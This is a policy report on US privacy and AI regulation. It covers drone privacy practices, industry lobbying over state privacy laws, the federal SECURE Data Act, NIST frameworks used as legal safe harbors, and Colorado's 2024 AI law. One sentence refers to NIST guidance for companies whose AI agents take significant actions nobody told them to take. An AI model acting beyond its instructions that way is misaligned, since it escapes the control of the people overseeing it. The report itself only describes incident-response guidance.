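The FAA left privacy largely to the states, but in February 2015 President Obama asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to bring companies and advocacy groups together to write recommended privacy practices for private drone use. According to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*, the participants agreed on a text in May 2016. Its 21 supporters included Amazon, Google's sister company X, news organizations and two privacy and civil liberties groups.

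The text recommended that drone operators avoid deliberately collecting identifiable information where people reasonably expect privacy, unless they had a compelling need. It also recommended that they publish a privacy policy, give notice where practical and avoid keeping data longer than reasonably necessary. Newsgatherers were exempt. In the *Letter from Privacy Groups to Participants in the NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process* (2016), the American Civil Liberties Union and two digital rights groups asked for changes to the text. GAO reports that some participants refused to sign because nobody could enforce the practices.

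The drafters did not want states to turn their work into law. They wrote that it was "not intended to serve as a template for future statutory or regulatory obligations", partly because compulsory standards could violate the First Amendment. The practices could still have some legal effect. Federal Trade Commission officials told GAO that they could act against a company that publicly promised to follow the practices and then did not.

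There is little sign that states used the Federal Aviation Administration's advice in their drone privacy laws. The Government Accountability Office found that 26 states had such laws by the end of 2019, but the examples it describes build on older state law. Louisiana added drones to its voyeurism and Peeping Tom crimes. Florida let people sue over drone images of them taken where nobody could have seen them from the ground. The Uniform Law Commission borrowed from Florida's statute and California's law against intrusive paparazzi when it tried to write a drone privacy law, but eventually proposed only that existing privacy law should cover drones.

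The wording of the practices may be one reason, since they relied on phrases such as "reasonable effort", whereas the CDC's opioid guideline had given legislators a number they could copy. The practices also dealt mostly with how companies handled data, while legislators were mainly worried about neighbors with cameras.

### State laws and federal rules since the fact sheets

According to the FAA, at least 44 states had passed drone laws by July 2023, on subjects such as privacy, prison smuggling, firefighting and police use. The agency had left most of these subjects to the states. That does not prove that its advice influenced them, because Texas and other states had begun legislating before 2015 and had their own reasons to punish voyeurs and smugglers.

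There is little evidence that the FAA's advice made states retreat from regulating drones. Newton lost its flight rules in court, and California's bill died before the FAA gave any advice. The Uniform Law Commission's early drafts cited altitude thresholds already in state law, 250 feet in Nevada and 400 feet in Oregon. In 2023 the FAA was still complaining that some jurisdictions were passing or considering limits on flight. The advice may have kept some legislators from proposing such limits, but states mostly acted within the areas left to them, and a few went beyond them.

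In 2023 the FAA reminded states that Congress had given only four federal departments the power to bring drones down. Louisiana nevertheless passed a law in 2025 allowing trained police officers to disable threatening drones. Federal law moved toward Louisiana's position that December, when Congress used its annual defense bill to give state and local police a limited power of this kind if they complete federal training.

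The FAA has meanwhile expanded its binding rules. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and location, which makes state privacy and trespass laws easier to enforce because police can trace an operator who has already left. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which would allow far more deliveries. An executive order that June had required the FAA to propose a way to restrict drones over critical infrastructure. Willett upheld Texas's flight bans largely because the FAA had left room for state rules, so a binding federal rule on that subject would make the bans harder to defend.

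## Privacy laws and industry lobbying in the states

The voluntary drone privacy practices of 2016 came from a process the Obama administration had adopted for consumer privacy in 2012. Companies and advocacy groups negotiated a code of conduct, and each company decided whether to follow it. No general federal privacy law backed these codes. Separate statutes covered health records, financial data, children's data and a few other kinds of information, but much of what websites and apps collected fell outside them.

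California passed a much stricter privacy law in 2018 than most of the states that followed. Those states based their milder laws on a text that technology companies preferred, and no federal grant or threatened lawsuit pushed them to do so.

### The federal policy of 2012

In February 2012 the White House published *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, a plan that set out seven principles called the "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights". Consumers should be able to control how companies use their data, understand companies' privacy practices, see and correct their records, and expect companies to keep their data secure. Companies should collect only what they reasonably need, use it in ways that fit the context in which people gave it, and be accountable for following the principles.

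Despite the name, nobody could enforce these rights directly unless Congress enacted them. The codes of conduct were meant to fill the gap. As with the later drone practices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it, but a competitor that never adopted the code had made no promise to break. Companies that adopted a code therefore took on a legal risk that others avoided, and the administration offered them little in return except the prospect of customers' trust and a promise that the FTC would look favorably on their compliance.

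To avoid relying on voluntary codes indefinitely, the administration asked Congress to enact the seven rights and create a safe harbor, under which the FTC would not enforce the new statute against a company that followed an approved code. It also asked Congress to preempt state laws that were inconsistent with the federal one. It argued that companies would have less incentive to negotiate codes if states could pass "more stringent requirements." Congress passed neither the rights nor the preemption, so the states kept the power the administration had wanted to limit.

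The FTC published its own report that March. It recommended best practices to companies and urged Congress to consider a general privacy law. LexBlog's *FTC's Privacy Report Suggests Tightening of Privacy Regime, Provides Guidance to Business* (2012) describes the best practices as "not legal requirements." The two main federal documents on consumer privacy in 2012 thus both presented voluntary rules as a step toward binding ones.

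### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later ran the drone talks, opened talks on a code for companies that use facial recognition. In June 2015 all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out.

They explained why in a joint statement posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to EFF (2015), the advocates wanted companies to get a person's permission before identifying them by their face in many situations. The industry side could not agree on any concrete situation where permission should be necessary. The advocates then tried a narrower case, in which a company that a person has never heard of identifies them by name as they walk down a public street, but the industry side did not agree to that either.

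Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their present or future business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015). NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, replied that it would continue with the process and expected consensus on notice, data security and some user control over sharing, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015).

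State law was already having more effect than the federal talks. Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar who signed the statement, said that because of state laws and business sense, most leading companies turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. Computerworld's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition standards* quotes him as saying that the trade associations were arguing for less protection than their own members gave. A code written on those terms would have recommended less protection than some companies already provided.

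The remaining participants finished their recommendations in June 2016. Eight advocates and groups, several of which had joined the walkout, said the document was "not worthy of being described as 'best practices,'" according to U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016).

### California's law and Virginia's law

California passed the first broad state privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018, and voters strengthened it by ballot initiative in November 2020. Virginia passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in early 2021. The table compares the two laws on the points that lobbyists and consumer groups fight over most. It draws mainly on *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021), which summarizes an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet that covers technology companies.

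| | California, after the 2020 vote | Virginia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed if a company breaks the security requirements | Not allowed |
| Opt-out signals | Companies must honor a one-click "global opt out" from the sale or advertising use of data | No such duty |
| Coverage | Includes data about employees and business contacts | Exempts many companies, including large ones |
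| Enforcement | Includes a new agency set up for the purpose | Attorney general only |

The opt-out signal probably makes the most difference to an ordinary user. Both laws let companies collect data until the person objects. Under Virginia's law, someone who uses a hundred websites has to find the right setting on each, and few people will. With a browser signal, that person can opt out of all of them at once.

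Lawsuits matter more to companies. If only the attorney general can sue, the state's budget limits how many violations lead to a case. Even California lets individuals sue only over security, so the two laws differ less on this point than one would expect from the public argument about lawsuits.

Virginia's version spread much further than California's. In early 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, counted 14 state privacy laws and found that all except California's closely followed a model that industry had first drafted. With the consumer group U.S. PIRG, it graded the 14 on enforcement, individual rights, definitions and other measures. Half failed and none earned an A, according to The Record's *State privacy laws have been crippled by big tech, new report says* (2024). The grades measure how far each law falls short of what EPIC wants, so a failing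 law may still give residents rights that people in states without a privacy law lack.

### How companies shaped the bills

Virginia's text takes its framework from a privacy bill that Washington state legislators introduced in January 2019, which in turn borrowed its structure from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland), a study of seven states by the advocacy group Issue One, reports that Microsoft's president telephoned legislators to support the Washington bill and that one of the company's policy directors crossed out sections of the final draft that it disliked. The attorney general's office asked for a right to sue, but lawmakers left it out. The bill died that April, and the Washington Privacy Act never became law, but lawyers still call most state privacy laws its descendants.

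Zeng and colleagues report that Amazon's contract lobbyist in Virginia wrote the text of the state's privacy bill and gave it to the sponsor, Senator Marsden. The legislature passed the bill about six weeks after it was introduced. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had 17 registered lobbyists in the state that session, up from 12. Amazon's political donations there rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.

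Supplying the first draft of a law is an efficient way to influence it, because later debate is about changes to that draft. This works best where legislators have the least help. Legislators told The Markup that technology companies had provided draft language in Utah, Virginia, Washington and Minnesota (The Next Web, 2022). The sponsor of Utah's 2022 bill said it had "a lot of input" from business. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, appeared beside him as counsel.

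When a legislator starts from a stronger text, companies try to change it or get a rival bill introduced. In 2020, Connecticut's Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, proposed a bill that would have let people sue. He told The Markup that the hearing room was "literally filled with every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford." The bill died that year and again in 2021. A different legislator sponsored the law that passed in 2022 and acknowledged working out its final language with Andrew Kingman of the same coalition. Consumer Reports supported that law only to keep a weaker bill from passing.

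Committees do not always know a witness's affiliations. In Virginia, Marsden introduced a speaker from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, as an expert who was not advocating for any industry. He said the group had "some corporate funding" but did not mention that Amazon was one of its funders and had referred him to FPF. A 2021 Alaska bill had stronger enforcement than Virginia's law. In March 2022, a Microsoft policy director gave a House committee there a 30-minute presentation on data privacy and answered its questions. The bill did not advance after that.

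Trade groups make the same requests in state after state. TechNet, which represents technology companies, testified or sent comments on privacy bills in at least ten states in 2021 and early 2022, more than any other organization, according to reporting by The Markup excerpted by Public Citizen. Industry wanted laws that barred private lawsuits, defined the "selling" of data narrowly and left it to people to opt out.

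Local businesses then join the opposition. In Vermont, the coalition coordinated with the state chamber of commerce, the grocers' association and the ski areas' association, according to *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), an account of the campaigns by the civil rights group Color Of Change. In Maine, L.L. Bean, car dealers and banks testified against a 2023 bill that would have limited data collection and allowed lawsuits. Local owners may have real worries about compliance costs, but legislators can't easily tell which witnesses a national group recruited.

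The last argument is usually that state laws should be uniform. Kingman told Maine's legislators that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly a quarter of the US population and that the bill would isolate the state's economy. This argument gets stronger each time another state adopts the template.

### How strong the lobbying evidence is

The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* is the best-known attempt to measure the pattern. In 2021 its reporters read bills, testimony and lobbying records from more than 20 states. They classed 14 of the 20 bills then under consideration as Virginia-like or weaker, meaning that a bill either made people opt out and gave them no right to sue, or did not address those points. This is a fair test of how weak the bills were, but a short or vague bill could meet it without any copying.

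A year later the reporters counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working in 31 states for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups. *Big Tech deploys lobbyists to states considering consumer privacy legislation*, a summary by the privacy trade association IAPP, puts the number in Utah at 23. Many of them presumably also lobbied on other subjects, such as taxes.

Spending totals may also be weak evidence of why a privacy bill failed. Microsoft's lobbying spending in Washington state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019, but Microsoft and Amazon are both based there and have many interests in state policy. Companies also spend more when a bill threatens them, so high spending may be a response to a strong bill.

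Maine's records are better because lobbyists there must name the bills they worked on. The State Privacy and Security Coalition spent about $44,000 over seven months, and Meta spent about $20,000 over four months, while reporting work only on the two rival privacy bills. Lobbyists filed 256 reports on the stronger bill, more than on any other bill that session, including the state budget. These sums are very small for the companies involved. The Markup made the same point about Connecticut, where the five largest companies had spent around $600,000 in a little over two years.

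The evidence that industry wrote the text of state privacy laws is stronger than the evidence that its money changed votes. Sponsors in Virginia, Utah and Connecticut have acknowledged the industry's role, and the resulting laws share their structure and many definitions. But seven case studies by an advocacy group cannot show what legislators would have passed without the lobbying. A legislature that wanted a moderate privacy law and had two staff members to write it might have chosen something like Virginia's anyway.

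Industry has also lost in some states. Washington's bill failed even with Microsoft behind it. In Maine, both bills failed, including the one that lobbyists for Meta and a cable company had helped draft. In 2023, Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican senator in Montana, introduced a bill modeled on Connecticut's law. Kingman praised the bill in public but privately urged him to drop the Connecticut model, which Kingman supported in Maryland three months later. Zolnikov kept most of the model. According to Zeng and colleagues, he said the suggestion that Montanans should have weaker protections than people in a handful of other states "really didn't bode well" with him.

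State laws have also moved away from Virginia's on particular points. Twelve states, including California and Montana, now require companies to honor opt-out signals, according to FPF's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. Minnesota and Connecticut let people contest some automated decisions about them, and a 2024 Maryland law directly limits data collection. Zeng and colleagues were encouraged that no industry-written bill passed in any state in 2025. Alabama has since passed one of the narrowest laws in the country, so the Virginia model still has influence.

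### The case for uniform, moderate rules

Companies have a serious argument for uniform privacy rules. A retailer that sells in every state must find out which definition of "sensitive data" applies to each customer, and a small one may have to pay a lawyer to do it. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that small businesses were struggling with the differences between state laws. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, pointed out that people in states without a privacy law get nothing from the state-by-state system.

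Democrats have made the argument too. In 2012 the Obama White House complained that 47 different state laws on notifying people of data breaches placed heavy burdens on companies "without much countervailing benefit for consumers," and asked for a single national rule to replace them.

The argument for moderate rules is separate. Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the full committee, cited competition with China as a reason to avoid European-style regulation. In Utah, the coalition's lobbyist told senators that California's law had cost the state billions of dollars and driven businesses out. The cost claim may be partly true, but the claim about departures is weak because a company would not escape the law by moving its offices, as with Palantir in Colorado.

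A desire for uniform state laws is no reason to prefer Virginia's rules to California's, since fifty strict laws would be as uniform as fifty mild ones. The industry's conduct in Montana suggests that it values a mild law more than one that matches other states' laws. The industry's defenders could fairly answer that lobbyists in any field take the best terms each legislature will offer.

### The federal bills

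Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022, when the American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee with support from both parties. That bill and another bipartisan proposal in 2024 failed because of disagreements over how to enforce the law, whether people could sue, and whether it should override state laws.

Only Republicans wrote the current bill, the SECURE Data Act. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on 22 April 2026 on behalf of a working group that the committee's chair had set up in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*). By then 22 states had privacy laws. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data.

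The think tank FPF finds the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. It would order a study of opt-out signals but not require companies to honor them. Like only three state laws, it does not require companies to assess the risks of their more dangerous uses of data. It bars private lawsuits. Before the FTC or a state attorney general could act, a company would get written notice and at least 45 days to correct the violation. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* notes that this right would never expire. A company could therefore wait for a regulator's notice and still avoid a penalty by fixing the violation in time.

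The bill would forbid states to keep or enforce any law that "relates to" its provisions. Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that Maryland could no longer stop companies from selling its residents' sensitive data, and that Californians would lose a tool for deleting their records from all data brokers at once, as reported in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Courts would have to decide which state laws the bill displaced, so states would not lose them on the day it passed. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* calls the bill worse than any privacy law the group has evaluated. *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues instead that the bill follows the direction many states were already taking.

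According to eMarketer's *Big Tech's funding of weak state data privacy laws*, former FTC chief technologist Ashkan Soltani said in 2021 that companies pushed weak state bills partly to show Congress "that there are weaker options." Utah's coalition lobbyist said in 2022 that he hoped other states and eventually Congress would adopt the Utah model. The 2026 bill is close to what he hoped for, which makes it easier to describe the bill as a consensus.

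It also revives a 2012 idea under which companies could write voluntary codes of conduct for the Commerce Secretary to approve. A company that followed an approved code would be legally presumed to comply with the statute. Among the states, only Tennessee has a comparable defense, which rests on a voluntary NIST privacy framework.

In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) reported in September that experts thought a federal privacy law highly unlikely that year, with Congress occupied by the midterm elections and other business.

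### Voluntary policy or a missing statute

The voluntary federal policy probably did little to weaken state privacy laws. If it had, the mild state laws should show the influence of the 2012 principles or the FTC's best practices. The evidence instead links those laws to European law, the failed Washington bill, Amazon's draft in Virginia and then one another. Several of the 2012 principles, such as reasonable limits on how much data companies collect, were stricter than what Virginia enacted. A state that had codified them faithfully might have had a stronger law.

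No state had passed a broad privacy law before the White House plan in 2012, so the plan did not interrupt a series of state laws. It might still have delayed the states. California's law came six years later, and legislators could have been waiting for Congress, a response that McCann and colleagues call deference.

The lack of a federal statute mattered more. If Congress had enacted the 2012 plan, including its preemption of state law, it might have blocked the stricter parts of California's law. Because Congress did not, California was free to act, and companies that had spent years resisting rules in Washington, D.C., had to turn their attention to state legislatures. Grid's *How Big Tech is quietly pushing for watered-down state privacy laws* reports that the industry began campaigning for milder state bills after the shock of California's 2018 law.

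The lack of a federal privacy statute cannot explain why California and Utah went in different directions, because it affected all fifty states. California's voters approved the 2020 changes directly on the ballot, so lobbyists had no committee in which to amend them, which may explain part of the difference. Elsewhere, legislatures relied heavily on a free template, as in the earlier worked example, but this one came mostly from the companies that the law would regulate rather than from a federal agency. The states with the smallest staffs had the most reason to accept it.

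## NIST frameworks written into state law

Tennessee's privacy defense is one of several state provisions that borrow from NIST. The agency develops measurements and technical standards and doesn't regulate companies or states, but state legislatures have given its voluntary frameworks legal effect. Some state laws protect companies from liability if they follow a framework, while others have required companies to follow one or explain how they use it.

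### What the three frameworks contain

NIST released its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and version 2.0 in February 2024. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists its six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. An organization that follows the framework inventories its systems and data, protects them, watches for intrusions, and plans how to contain an attack and restore service, with senior managers overseeing the work.

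The Privacy Framework of January 2020 applies similar methods to the harm organizations can cause people by handling their data. IAPP's *An updated NIST Privacy Framework* describes it as a voluntary roadmap that covers data from collection to disposal.

The AI Risk Management Framework followed in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under the map function, for example, an organization documents what an AI system does not know and how people will use and oversee its output (Bowen, 2025, *AI Is A Hot Topic Among Lawmakers*). NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) also describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security and fairness. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion document for systems that produce text, images and similar content.

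Congress directed NIST to offer organizations a resource for managing AI risks, so NIST wrote a voluntary AI framework general enough for organizations of any size in any industry. That generality makes compliance hard to judge. NIST has no standard process for certifying that a company follows its frameworks, a problem the law firm Vorys raised in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*.

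The three frameworks date from three different administrations, and all were still in use in late 2026. NIST released a draft of Privacy Framework 1.1 in 2025 but had not published the final version by 5 November 2026, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI framework. NIST was still revising it in 2026.

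NIST has also adopted the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", but it kept the AI framework on its renamed topic page. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, draws on the Cybersecurity Framework to set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take.

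### Ohio, Tennessee and Texas

A safe harbor protects a company from liability, wholly or partly, if it follows a named standard. It can be an affirmative defense, which the company has to raise and prove, and which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the court assumes some fact in the company's favor, such as that it took reasonable care, only until the other side produces enough evidence against it.

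| | Ohio, 2018 | Tennessee, 2023 | Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Lawsuits over data breaches | Attorney general's cases under the privacy law | Attorney general's cases under the AI law |
| Framework | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or another listed one | NIST's Privacy Framework or "other documented policies" | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized AI framework |
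| Further condition | Program suits the company's size, data and resources | Company gives people their rights under the law | Company finds the violation through its own internal review |
| Time to follow a revision | One year | Two years | None stated |

Ohio's law was the first of its kind in the country. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company that creates a written security program and complies with it has a defense against tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that poor security led to a breach. The defense does not cover a customer's claim for breach of contract. Hospitals and banks can qualify by meeting the federal security rules that already apply to them.

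The bill first introduced in the Tennessee General Assembly (2023) would have required every covered company to run a program that conformed to the Privacy Framework, and would have given companies that did so an affirmative defense. The enacted version kept the defense but no longer required companies to conform to the framework.

Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $15,000 to $7,500 per violation. The law firm Mintz (2023) notes that they limited the law to companies with more than $25 million in revenue and raised the usual coverage threshold from 100,000 consumers to 175,000. But they strengthened one right by letting people opt out of targeted advertising and some automated profiling as well as the sale of their data.

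The two texts do not show why the duty disappeared. Opponents could easily have cited NIST's description of its framework as voluntary, an argument like the one carmakers used in California. But industry lobbying, which shaped privacy bills in many other states, could explain the change just as well.

The defense that survived does not excuse a company from honoring the rights the law grants people, such as the right to have their data deleted, but it might cover a company that skipped a required risk assessment. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days' notice and drop the matter if the company fixes the violation, so the defense matters only to a company that has not done so. The phrase "other documented policies, standards, and procedures designed to safeguard consumer privacy" might extend the defense to policies that a company wrote for itself. Mintz considered it an open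 question how courts would interpret the provision.

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. The condition of substantial compliance with NIST's framework applies only to internal review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the law the same way, but lawyers often misread it. The firm Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the framework as a separate ground for avoiding liability. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank FPF, likewise describes an affirmative defense for companies that comply with the framework.

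Texas law also contains a rebuttable presumption that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not they follow NIST. The presumption's effect is unclear, because the chapter imposes no duty of reasonable care and most of its prohibitions for companies depend on intent.

Texas had considered a broader approach. Capriglione's earlier bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, proposed rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas including housing and insurance. NIST's framework probably did not cause the move to a narrower law, since it treats unintended bias as a risk to manage and gives no reason to require proof of intent. Governor Greg Abbott was more concerned about binding federal action. When he signed the law in June 2025, his office issued a message that mentioned a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws and the "loss of substantial federal funds" for states that ignored it. He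 signed anyway because it was unclear what Congress would do.

### Frameworks as duties and disclosure topics

Colorado's 2024 AI law, since replaced, required any company that used a high-risk AI system to make important decisions about people to run a risk management program. The program had to be reasonable in light of NIST's voluntary AI framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or a comparable framework.

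The 2024 law used both kinds of safe harbor. A company that met the law's duties was rebuttably presumed to have used reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Separately, a company had an affirmative defense if it proved that it had discovered and fixed a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework. Texas's list of ways to discover a violation closely resembles this one, but Texas doesn't require the company to fix the violation, and it requires compliance with a framework only when the company finds the violation through internal review. The resemblance may explain why some summaries of the Texas law are wrong.

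Bowen, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, argues that NIST's AI framework is closer to Colorado's law than to the White House's AI policy. When the December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's law, it opposed a state that had told companies to follow a federal document.

Montana enacted a narrower duty, which requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. In April 2026 NIST began planning a version of its AI framework for critical infrastructure, which could eventually supply much of the content for Montana's rule.

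California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety practices. Fryc notes that the California wording does not name NIST. The public learns what a company does, as it would have from the safety letter that California once planned to require for driverless cars, but this provision sets no minimum.

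A state that names a framework in its law also has to decide what happens when the framework changes. Ohio, Tennessee and Texas tell companies to keep up with revisions, so NIST can change the requirements for a state legal defense without a vote in the state legislature. If NIST removed a risk from the Generative AI Profile, a company could stop managing that risk and still satisfy the Texas condition.

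When a state law follows the current version of a NIST framework, a federal revision can weaken the state rule more directly than in California, where the DMV had to amend its own text after NHTSA abandoned the safety letter. So far the likely effect is small. The White House ordered changes to the main AI framework, but the topics it wants removed have little to do with what Texas prohibits, and Texas also accepts other recognized frameworks. A revision that removed testing for bias would matter much more in a state with a duty like Colorado's. A legislature can avoid the problem by naming a fixed version, but its law will gradually go out of date.

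### Voluntary standards as evidence in court

A voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often let both sides use industry standards to argue about what reasonable care required.

Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina case about a child hurt on a school playground. The disputed evidence included federal playground safety guidelines that schools did not have to follow. The appeals court held that such evidence is often highly relevant to the standard of care. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible" on the standard of care.

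Unlike a safe harbor, this use of a standard can hurt the company as well as help it. A plaintiff may point to a recommended test that the company skipped, and a jury may decide that following the standard was not enough.

Compliance can also help in product liability cases, where a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, though a minority of states exclude evidence of compliance. It can reduce the risk of punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, but it does not reliably prevent them. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, a 2008 Tennessee case, the company had followed industry standards but still faced punitive damages because it knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it.

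Fryc goes too far in arguing that courts already use NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care. The decisions cited in support concern playgrounds, ships, cars and tires, and none applied the AI framework. They are good evidence, though, that a court would admit the framework. In *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026), the consultancy KPMG makes the more modest prediction that regulators may use a separate voluntary NIST document, still in draft, as a benchmark for judging a company's diligence.

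### One complaint in three states

Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to score rental applicants, follows NIST's AI framework, including the Generative AI Profile, and keeps good records. A rejected applicant complains that the tool gives lower scores to people of her ethnic group. Ordinary housing discrimination law applies to the landlord in every state, so the difference between states is what the NIST program adds.

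In Texas, she cannot sue under the AI law, but she can complain to the attorney general, who may demand information about how the company measures and monitors the tool. Good records make that demand easier to answer. To win, the attorney general would have to show that the company intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone would not prove intent. The company would probably win even without a NIST program.

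Even if the company had violated the law, it would have 60 days to fix the violation. If it didn't, it could face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation. The NIST program would protect it only if it had discovered the violation through an internal review. If it had learned of the violation from a test or from the applicant's own letter, it could claim protection without following any framework.

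Colorado's 2024 law would have required the program, and a company without one would have broken the law even if its tool were fair. The law also covered unintended discrimination. If the company had the program and met its other duties, the attorney general would have had to overcome the presumption that it used reasonable care, perhaps with the company's own records showing that it had measured the gap in scores and done nothing. A company that had found the gap and fixed it could have used the affirmative defense.

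In a state with no AI statute, the program has no formal legal effect. If the applicant sued for negligence, the company could offer the program as evidence of care, though courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims over purely financial losses. In a discrimination case, the records might help the company show that the scores predict whether tenants pay rent, but they might also be evidence that the company knew about the gap.

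The program is therefore worth most in Colorado, the only one of the three that would have required it.

### Do safe harbors improve company practice?

A safe harbor can make a company's liability depend on its paperwork rather than its results. NIST's frameworks mostly describe processes, so a company can document its AI system's weaknesses thoroughly and still use a system that treats people badly. Ohio's defense applies after a data breach, so if the company qualifies, customers whose data was stolen lose their negligence claims. Because NIST does not certify anyone, a court may have to rely on the company's own documents and on each side's paid experts.

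Supporters reply that most companies face no detailed security rule, and that a reward may get them to adopt one. LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* presents Ohio as the first state to encourage good security this way instead of punishing companies that fall short of a particular framework. The company must also follow its program, so just having a written one should not be enough to qualify. Even careful companies get hacked, so a breach by itself is weak evidence of how well a company protected its data.

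The reply is fairly convincing for Ohio, although the state did give something up, since negligence law already required companies to take reasonable care. It is less convincing for AI systems that make decisions about people, because a company can compare how its tool scores different groups, and a legislature could therefore reward good results directly. Tennessee's version is the weakest of the three because it accepts a company's "other documented policies" without setting any standard for them.

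Some newer proposals require more than a written program. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI developers from certain product liability suits only if they tested their systems and gave the state attorney general a data sheet that included the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

There is little evidence on whether any of these laws changed what companies do. Companies adopt security frameworks for other reasons too, such as demands from insurers and large customers, so a rise in adoption in Ohio would not prove that the law caused it. Cybersecurity safe harbors do appeal to legislators, and Utah and Connecticut passed their own in 2021. Purely voluntary advice leaves gaps. By 2019, most companies with a California permit to test driverless cars had not submitted NHTSA's safety self-assessment, though an incentive might have persuaded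 more of them to do so.

Harm is just as hard to measure. A safe harbor can hurt people by causing them to lose a lawsuit, settle for less or never sue, and court records capture only the lost lawsuits well. The laws in Tennessee and Texas took effect in July 2025 and January 2026, too recently to have produced much evidence of either kind.

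## Colorado's AI law, from 2024 to its replacement in 2026

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to build risk programs around NIST's framework or a comparable one, never took effect. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before the start date. By then, President Trump had criticized the law in an executive order and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against it. Federal pressure alone doesn't explain the replacement, though, because the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law, and a draft replacement existed before anyone sued.

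### The 2024 law and the governor's doubts

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or play a substantial part in making, consequential decisions about Colorado residents. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The law placed duties on developers, which build or substantially modify a system, and on deployers, which use it. A firm that sells software for scoring job applications is a developer, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

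Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Differential impact means a rule leaves one group worse off without anyone intending it. A company that took reasonable care would have met this duty even if its tool discriminated, though it could still have faced a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

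Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024. The National Law Review reports that he told legislators in a letter that he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the bill, called it a significant step forward, according to *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release from Manny for Colorado, another sponsor's campaign site.

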